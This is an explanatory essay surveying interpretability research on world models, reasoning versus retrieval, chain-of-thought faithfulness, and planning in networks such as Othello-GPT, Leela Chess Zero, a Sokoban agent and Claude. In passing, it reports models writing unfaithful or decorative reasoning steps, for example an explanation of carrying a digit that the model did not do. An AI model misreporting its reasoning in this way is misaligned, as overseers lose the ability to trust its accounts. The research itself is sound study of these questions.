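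Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could alter the model's representation of the board just by adding or subtracting the direction for a tile, and the predicted moves changed to match. This evidence persuaded Melanie Mitchell, who, with collaborators, had tried and failed to disprove the result.

The network's internal representation of the board explains its moves less well late in the game. In some late positions, the network seems to settle on legal moves in earlier layers, before it finishes working out the board. Few squares are empty late in the game, and many of those are legal moves, so the network could do well by naming an empty square. It may therefore use the board for most of the game and a shortcut near the end.

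A commenter on Melanie Mitchell's first post objected more generally that every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so information about the board is a statistical property of the moves, and finding it in the network can't show that the network goes beyond statistics. This seems right, but the problem is more with the question than with the finding. If "statistics" includes everything that follows from the moves, then even a perfect model of Othello is statistics, and using statistics and having a world model are no longer alternatives.

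### How does it work out the board?

In 2024 a group of students in a programme run by Nanda looked at how Othello-GPT computes the board. They expected to find a neat procedure but found "many independent decision rules", each covering a small part of the board. Melanie Mitchell gives two examples, each from a single neuron:

- If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to that player.
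- If B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty.

Both rules are heuristics and can be wrong. If the player already owns B4 and the opponent owns C4, playing A4 traps nothing in that row. C4 stays with the opponent, although the rule about C4 assigns it to the player. The rule about B4 fails whenever someone plays B4 after A4. The effects of many such rules add up, and the total is almost always right. The students conjectured that the network had no short, exact algorithm for updating the board.

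This does not overturn the earlier result, though people cite it as if it did. A world model is something a network represents, and heuristics are a way of computing it, so "World model or bag of heuristics?" is a false dichotomy for Othello-GPT. The network works out the board with hundreds of local rules, represents it, and uses that representation to choose moves.

The local rules still affect how the network generalises. A single procedure for trapping tiles would work equally well everywhere on the board, but a network with local rules has to learn each corner and edge separately, so its mistakes should cluster in arrangements that were rare in training. Someone would need to know about the heuristics to predict these mistakes, and about the world model to predict that altering one tile changes the network's moves correctly.

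In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello experiments with seven models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board from all seven, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models represented it in very similar ways. So the finding extends beyond one small network. But their evidence mainly concerns what researchers can decode, and it doesn't show whether the larger models compute the board by local rules.

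### Epicycles

Melanie Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient enough to be the kind of world model people have. Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions. On this view, the network predicts well but could not adapt to a new situation, such as a 10×10 board. Mitchell suspects that large language models succeed through similar but much larger collections of rules, and concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that they have abstract world models.

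Ptolemy's system is an awkward example for a sceptic, because by most standards it was a world model, though a limited one. Astronomers could use it to predict where Mars would be the following year. But it was wrong about which bodies orbit which, and it could not have predicted how the planets would move if the Sun were heavier.

The 10×10 board isn't a fair test either. Othello-GPT has tokens only for the squares of an ordinary board, so it couldn't output a move in a ninth row however it works internally. A fairer test would be to continue training it on the larger board and compare it with a new network trained from scratch. If Othello-GPT had learned something general about trapping tiles, it should learn the larger game much faster than the new network.

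Mitchell also guesses at why people would differ from networks. People have little working memory and can't learn millions of specific rules, so they have to find general ones, and machines might need similar constraints. The modular addition networks fit this guess quite well, since they needed a constraint on their weights to find a general method.

### Good directions, bad map

Othello-GPT represents its board fairly consistently, but accurate output doesn't guarantee a consistent representation. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time. A probe could also usually read the car's current location from their activity, so by the usual tests they seemed to have learned the street map.

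Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same routes are open to both, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations for each. The networks often didn't. They also failed to distinguish between corners from which different routes were possible.

The researchers reconstructed the map that would best explain one network's directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. Because of these faults, the share of journeys that the network completed correctly fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds when the researchers forced detours at about 1% of turns.

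A network trained on random wandering had a much more consistent map than those trained on efficient routes, and coped better with detours. Likewise, an Othello network trained on random games did better on the consistency test than one trained on championship games. Efficient routes and expert games leave out most of the possible moves, so a network trained on them sees little of what happens after those moves. This may also explain why Li and colleagues got better results from random games than from expert ones.

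Networks of the same kind learned better or worse maps depending on which routes they saw, so the question "Do transformers learn maps when they learn routes?" has no single answer. Nearly all of these networks would have gotten a perfect score on a test of whether each turn is legal.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network's model would transfer to a related problem. They trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their stars until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to report the force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

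F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been predicting positions by something like Newton's method, it should have needed little extra training to report the force.

The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that described its predictions, the formula they found made no physical sense and changed with each sample of solar systems.

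This is less surprising than it sounds, because you can predict an orbit without knowing the forces behind it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that worked out the ellipse from the first few positions and followed it round would predict very well without representing gravity. In Andreas's terms, it would have an orrery and not a simulator. The experiment is strong evidence against a simulator, although the network might have had one that further training failed to use.

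The same group tried this on Othello, and the result complicates the earlier ones. After a little extra training on a new task, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the tiles differed. The networks had originally learned to produce legal moves, and such boards are interchangeable for that purpose. A probe may be able to read every tile, but a network apparently carries over most readily the information it needed for its old task.

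### Models trained on ordinary text

Othello, taxi routes and orbits are convenient test cases because researchers know the true state at every step. Ordinary text describes countless things incompletely and sometimes falsely. Researchers have nonetheless run similar tests on language models, usually covering small parts of the world.

In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied two language models, BART and T5, on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. A text might describe each beaker's contents and then someone emptying one. The researchers could tell from the models' activity which beakers were empty, often even when the text only implied this. They then replaced the activity for one beaker with activity from a text in which somebody had emptied it. The models tended to continue the text as though that beaker was empty, so they were using the information about which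 beakers were empty, at least in these simple situations.

Two years later, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Meta's Llama 2 models. The probes' predictions formed a recognisable but distorted map of the world. This is good evidence that the models contain decodable information about location. It doesn't show that they would use this information to say which of two cities is further north, or that they would detect a contradiction among their answers about three cities.

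Melanie Mitchell would call the place-name case a map and the beaker-story case something like an orrery, since the stories involve change but no wider knowledge of causes. When she wrote this in early 2025, there was little evidence of detailed simulation in language models. Models have since improved a great deal and now solve many problems that seem to require such simulation, but the taxi networks showed that a correct answer doesn't reveal which kind of internal model produced it. Mitchell's advice still applies. She recommends deciding which questions a world model should be able to answer, how easily, and how well it should adapt to something new.

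Current models may also represent the world in their chain of thought. Othello-GPT had to work out the whole board inside its layers before each move, but a reasoning model can write the board out, update it after each move and read it back. It may then follow a game perfectly with only a rough representation of the board in its internal activity, because the most accurate copy is in the text. A researcher who trained probes on a single layer and found only this rough representation would underestimate how well the whole system tracks the board.

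## Do reasoning models reason or retrieve?

A reasoning model that writes out an Othello board benefits only if it then uses what it wrote. People often treat the written steps as proof that a model reasons, and treat flaws in the steps as proof that it retrieves solutions from its training data. This merges three questions:

- Is the answer right?
- Does the written chain of thought cause the answer?
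- Does the method generalise to problems unlike those in training?

A student who copies a proof from a textbook has the right answer and correct steps, but may be unable to do the next exercise. Another student might use a good method to do a sum mentally, then invent working for the teacher that misrepresents how they did it.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most famous evidence against reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor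 may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

The team compared reasoning models with similar models that don't think in writing, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without written thinking did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

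*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, argued that these results show reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution, a conclusion that would affect forecasts.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, found a serious mistake. A boat for three can't get six or more pairs across, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes, but pointed out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

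Lawsen also blamed limits on output. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks wouldn't fit in 64,000 tokens, and one model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Output limits explain little of the collapse, which began at 7 or 8 disks. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and a model that was only shortening its output would have stopped there instead of making an illegal move.

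In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and several nearly always succeeded. But many textbooks include such programs, so a model could have memorised one. The result shows that a model may be able to state a method that it can't carry out by writing each move itself.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, the model began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. With four seats, one pair can ferry all the others across by repeating a simple pattern, but with three seats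 there are few legal routes.

### Is a sudden collapse a sign of retrieval?

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a two-option framing in which a model's accuracy should decline gradually if it follows an algorithm and collapse if it relies on heuristics. The paper tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy.

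Their own formula for Hanoi undermines this test. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of getting every move right with n disks is p^(2^n − 1). That chance falls very fast as n grows, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula, in which small errors in attention build up over the length of a task until a wrong token wins. Accuracy depends on the length c and two other numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is the number of directions, q, in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

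accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here is what both formulas give for Hanoi, with invented values for the error rates:

| Disks | Moves | 0.5% chance of error per move | Accumulating errors (q = 2, r = 0.00006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 64% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 23% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% | 2% |

Both columns describe a solver that uses the right method at every size but makes small errors, so an abrupt collapse is not evidence against the use of an algorithm.

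Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, though it failed completely on one task. A formula with a constant chance of error per token fitted badly. The Apple results are also evidence against a constant chance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move had the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

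The collapse may also be limited to older models. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes it to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he says that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The drops that Utsho and colleagues found don't contradict this, since GPT-5 Pro predates GPT-5.5. The article cites no test of Bubeck's claim, but if different training removes the collapse, then the collapse isn't a limit on language models in general.

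### Does the written text cause the answer?

Reasoning models clearly do better when they write before answering. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as with no reasoning. The text could help because of its content, or just because it gives the network more positions in which to compute.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, separated these possibilities. They belong to the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Some networks learned from mazes paired with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored them. For other networks, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. They then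 tested the networks on new mazes and on cave-like maps with open spaces and loops:

| Text before the answer in training | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Search record for the right maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0.2% |

The networks trained on shuffled records solved most of the mazes, though they never wrote a valid record of a search through the maze they were given. When the researchers trained networks on one type of cave-like map and tested them on another, those trained on shuffled records solved 95.4% of the mazes, compared with 62.1% for those trained on correct records.

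Training on correct records didn't guarantee correct written steps either. One network trained on correct records solved some mazes harder than those in training, but only about half of its correct answers to the hardest mazes came after a valid record. Reinforcement learning raised another network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

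In the shuffled case, the answers were mostly right, the written steps were wrong, and the method worked on new mazes but almost never on caves. "Does it reason or retrieve?" has no useful answer for such a network, but the three narrower questions do.

These networks were small and did nothing but mazes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied ordinary reasoning models on mathematics problems. They scored each step of a chain of thought as follows:

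1. Slightly change the numbers in the step, make the model answer at once, and measure how much its confidence in its original answer changes.
2. Do the same after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps.
3. Average the sizes of the two changes.

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is then (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 0.175. Zhao and colleagues regard a step that scores 0.005 or less as decorative.

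By this measure, about 30% of the steps were decorative in Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. The models kept most of their accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but quickly lost it when the highest-scoring steps were removed. They therefore depended on part of what they wrote.

A reasoning step can score low because it checks a result that was already correct, so it shouldn't change the answer. But when the earlier numbers are wrong, a correct check should fix the answer, and in some cases the models didn't use it. The researchers could make a model use such a step by adding a particular direction to its internal activity, which suggests that something inside the model controls whether it relies on a step.

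### Thinking in dots

An unfaithful chain of thought is a poor record of how the model got its answer, but it doesn't show that the model got there without reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did calculate 36 + 59, even though it falsely explained that it had carried the 1. A plausible chain of thought doesn't show that the model reasoned, either. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, rightly warns against reading these texts as thoughts, but that warning leaves open what happens inside the network.

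The clearest test replaces the text with meaningless filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The network failed on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but got them all right when it could first produce a row of dots. The dots gave it positions where it could add many pairs at once and then look for a third item to complete each sum.

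Dots can't replace every chain of thought, because later steps can build on a written number, while a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed. Dots therefore allow more computation in parallel but not a longer sequence of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues also found that the network needed special training to learn to use dots, and large models of the time gained nothing from them.

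Some newer models do benefit without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when dots came between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

They then converted the model's internal activity at the dots to logits to see what it was computing there. When it had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number appeared at the early dots and the other at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

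To test whether the answer depended on this activity, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the keys and values stored at the dots, which later positions read through attention, from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave it as the answer 13% of the time. The activity at the dots therefore helped cause the answer, but it was not the only route to it.

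This model retrieved two facts and then added them, so it both retrieved and reasoned, although the question presents these as alternatives. Neither step appeared in its visible text. The model had to work out the intermediate values in the equations because they depended on numbers in the prompt.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models work, but rejects the choice between pattern matching and reasoning. In the Quanta article, he places them "somewhere in the middle", closer to pattern matching, and calls what they do approximate retrieval. On his view, a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions. The text it writes before answering is like mumbling to jog your memory, and helps the model produce suitable pieces of solutions and stitch them together. Training that rewards correct, checkable answers favours the combinations that produce them. Kambhampati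 thinks that most of the time the models probably don't learn the algorithm.

This explains why irrelevant text can help, but hidden computation explains that equally well. It also explains why models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, but anyone who thinks reinforcement learning teaches models to reason would expect the same.

A more telling prediction is that models do worse on rare kinds of problem, even when these are no harder. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose training text they could search. Its accuracy on word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they rewrote the problems in less common forms. For up to 67% of the wrong tokens, the strongest influence they found was how often the token follows the words just before it. In one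 counting task, the model wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times", apparently because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

That looks a lot like retrieval, but the rarer forms included longer numbers, decimals and base 2, which make the arithmetic harder for almost any method. A fairer test would change only how common the problem is, for example by asking the model to count rare fruits in lists of the same length.

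The evidence from unfamiliar games is also mixed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-5.5's attempts at a game based on mirror images. The model kept returning to familiar games, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, as approximate retrieval would predict. But it also named the mirror effect, though it then failed to act on it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs in River Crossing is harder to explain by retrieval. Probably no one had published that list of nearly 200 crossings, and the version with five pairs and a three-person boat must be far more common in puzzle books. Even if the model retrieved the ferrying pattern and repeated it, as Kambhampati could reply, it was carrying out an algorithm by repeating the pattern until everyone was across while keeping track of who was where.

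The approximate retrieval hypothesis needs a limit on how different a stored example can be from the new problem. If the example has to be close, the hypothesis makes risky predictions, and some seem to be wrong. If using any general method learned from examples counts as retrieval, the hypothesis covers most of what people call reasoning and no longer predicts where models will fail.

### Valid or merely plausible?

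Logic offers a cleaner way to separate reasoning from stored knowledge, because whether an argument is valid depends only on its form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right continuation is C. They found a circuit that works in three stages:

1. Early layers favour B, because the text has already said "All A are B".
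2. Attention heads detect that B has occurred twice, and another head lowers its logit.
3. Further heads carry C to the final position, where it now wins.

Replacing the output of these heads with its average lowered performance, but the model still did the task when all the other heads were averaged instead. The circuit thus recites first and then corrects the result. It works on arbitrary letters, so it doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. It is still a limited kind of logic, because suppressing a repeated term doesn't depend on what "all" means.

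The circuit was also necessary when words replaced the letters, but heads that carry world knowledge contributed too. From "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond", it follows that all pilots are blond. The circuit favours "blond", while the model's knowledge about pilots may favour another word. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in larger and newer models, where other heads contributed in more complicated ways.

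*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this conflict with about 16,000 valid and invalid arguments whose content was plausible or implausible. "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors" is plausible but invalid, since the readers who are professors may not be students. Probes could decode both validity and plausibility from the models' activity, most clearly about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

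The researchers then added a direction to that activity, taken from the difference between correct judgements and those misled by plausibility. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 85.1% and more than halved the influence of plausibility. A fixed direction didn't help every model, but choosing its sign separately for each argument improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Reversing the direction shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so some of the gain may come from making a model more likely to give one answer regardless of the argument.

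*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) suggests why models confuse the two. Across models, the more closely a model's internal directions for validity and plausibility align, the more its judgments of validity depend on plausibility. If the directions overlap, evidence that a conclusion is believable also counts as evidence that it follows from the premises.

Models sometimes accept a bad argument with a believable conclusion. People do too, and nobody concludes that they can't reason logically. A model that makes this mistake may have a circuit for the argument's form that something else outweighed. This is why Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, instead of which category language models belong to.

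### A proof of an open problem

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. The problem is extremely hard for large n.

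The proof shows that the answer is right. It also rules out the simplest kind of retrieval, reciting a memorized proof, because nobody had written this one before. Anyone who took the Apple study to mean that reasoning models can't go beyond their training data has to explain this result.

The result is consistent with the approximate retrieval hypothesis if retrieval includes combining known techniques in ways that nobody has tried. Kambhampati welcomed it ("We are in wondrous times") without giving up the hypothesis. But mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques, so retrieval in this sense doesn't rule out original research.

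The surrounding system also affects how much we can learn about a model from its proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works with Lean, a program that checks proofs. A system with a strict checker can succeed even if most of the model's attempts are bad guesses. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's model worked without such a checker, by reasoning "like a human would", so its proof is better evidence about the model itself.

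A single proof is weak evidence of how widely the model's method generalises. It also doesn't show whether the written chain of thought caused the answer. OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, although Bubeck told Quanta that it had released the chain of thought itself. To test which steps mattered, researchers would need the original text and a way to rerun the model with some steps changed. To find out what the model computed between the steps, they would also need its weights.

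## Do networks plan ahead or react to patterns?

A reasoning model can write out a plan and then follow it, and anyone can read the plan. It is harder to tell whether a network plans internally, before it produces a token or a move. Much of the confusion comes from three words:

- Search is considering several possible futures and choosing among them.
- Planning is letting a represented future step shape the present one.
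- Reacting is choosing from the present situation without representing any later step.

Planning doesn't require search, though people who ask whether a network plans or reacts often assume it does. A driver who changes lanes because of a turning half a mile ahead is planning, even if they never consider another route. Search can also rely on reactions. A conventional chess engine searches many sequences of moves, then scores the position at the end of each with a quick evaluation that looks no further ahead. And every network reacts in the sense that its output depends only on its input. If a model picks a rhyme before it writes a line, that choice still depends on the preceding text, so the fact that a model responds only to the text so far is not evidence against planning.

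Researchers define planning differently. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) says that a network represents a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions and changing what the probe reads changes those actions. It treats search as a separate question. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also requires the network to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, which brings planning closer to search.

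### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could learn to play from a chess engine that searches ahead. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

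The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast chess games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have solved most of them by looking up stored positions.

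"No explicit search" describes the program around the network, not what happens in its layers. If the network looks ahead through a sequence of steps, networks with more layers should play better. Ruoss and colleagues tested this on smaller networks that all had the same number of weights. The networks solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth clearly helps up to a point, but it could help in many ways, so this is weak evidence of look-ahead.

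The networks also played indecisively when they were winning easily. In one game, a network could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. It might then switch to another winning idea, and it sometimes ended up with a draw. The way the networks were trained and used could explain this even if they can plan. The researchers had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so training didn't favour the faster one. The network also sees only the current board and has no record of its previous moves.

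Good moves also don't show whether a network plans ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents another network's discovery of Nigel Short's famous long king walk as long-term planning. But a network could find such a walk one step at a time if each step slightly improved the position.

### A move that hasn't happened yet

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Leela normally combines search with a network that proposes moves, but the paper studies the network without search. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the square where the piece lands.

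The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning line. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, about 22,500 in all. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks terrible to anyone who doesn't foresee the rook move.

The researchers ran three main tests:

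- They patched in activity from a slightly altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
- They found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In over 10% of puzzles, it would have turned a probability of 50% into 18% or less.
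- They trained a simple probe to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply. It was right up to 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Leela therefore plans in the sense defined above, at least in positions chosen because they seem to require planning. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, which suggests a limited form of search. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move in a sequence (the player's own fourth), though these weakened with distance.

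### The right move, overruled

A network can also plan correctly and then not follow the plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted Leela's activity after each layer into probabilities for moves. In 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. Leela solved another 23,601 puzzles. The positions were selected much as Jenner and colleagues had selected theirs.

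The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention weight still made the right move less probable. But the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

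To test whether this preference was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had got wrong before and failed 129 that it had got right. They haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety, but the intervention is good evidence that the preference matters.

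In these positions Leela both plans and reacts to patterns, and the reaction determines its move. Its look-ahead finds the sacrifice but it plays something else, so someone who tested only its moves would wrongly conclude that it had missed the sacrifice. Someone who studied only its look-ahead would expect it to play the sacrifice.

### Plans made of one-square rules

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal activity from one step to the next. This network learned from rewards, mainly for placing boxes and finishing levels, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

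Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of this kind to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced a shorter route with a longer one when the shorter one proved impassable.

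Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network and could predict over 90% of its box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited the activity at a box's square to indicate a different direction. On hard levels, the box went the new way about half the time. Many of the failed edits would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

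Giving the network six extra computing steps on the opening position before its first move also raised its success rate by 4.7%. During those steps the plan became longer and more accurate, and the network was less likely to rush the first box onto a target and block the others.

Early in a level, the network often walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a small penalty. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. About three-quarters of the early circles disappeared when the researchers gave it the six extra steps to compute, so most of them seem to be a way of gaining time to compute.

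In 2024 the team tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism, and it looks more like search:

1. The network marks the beginnings of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time, preferably in a straight line.
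3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

Each rule covers only a small patch of the board and works much like a reflex. For example, if a path runs right through a square, a rule extends it to the next one. Together the rules build routes, discard bad ones and select from the rest. "Reflexes or planning?" is therefore a false dichotomy for this network, because reflex-like rules produce its plans. The mechanism still affects which path the network takes. It usually picks the shorter of two paths, but only because the shorter one connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. They also consider the network an example of a learned optimiser, a kind of system that worries many AI safety researchers.

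### Writing towards a rhyme

A language model has no board on which to mark a path, but a rhyme gives it a reason to look ahead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic recounts that the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. An attribution graph suggested otherwise, and they tested it in the model itself:

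1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
2. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green". This changed which final word was likely, but only if they did it at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
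3. The "rabbit" features also promoted earlier words in the line, such as "like", which sets up a comparison. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose words that led to "habit" instead.
4. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers strengthened the features for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

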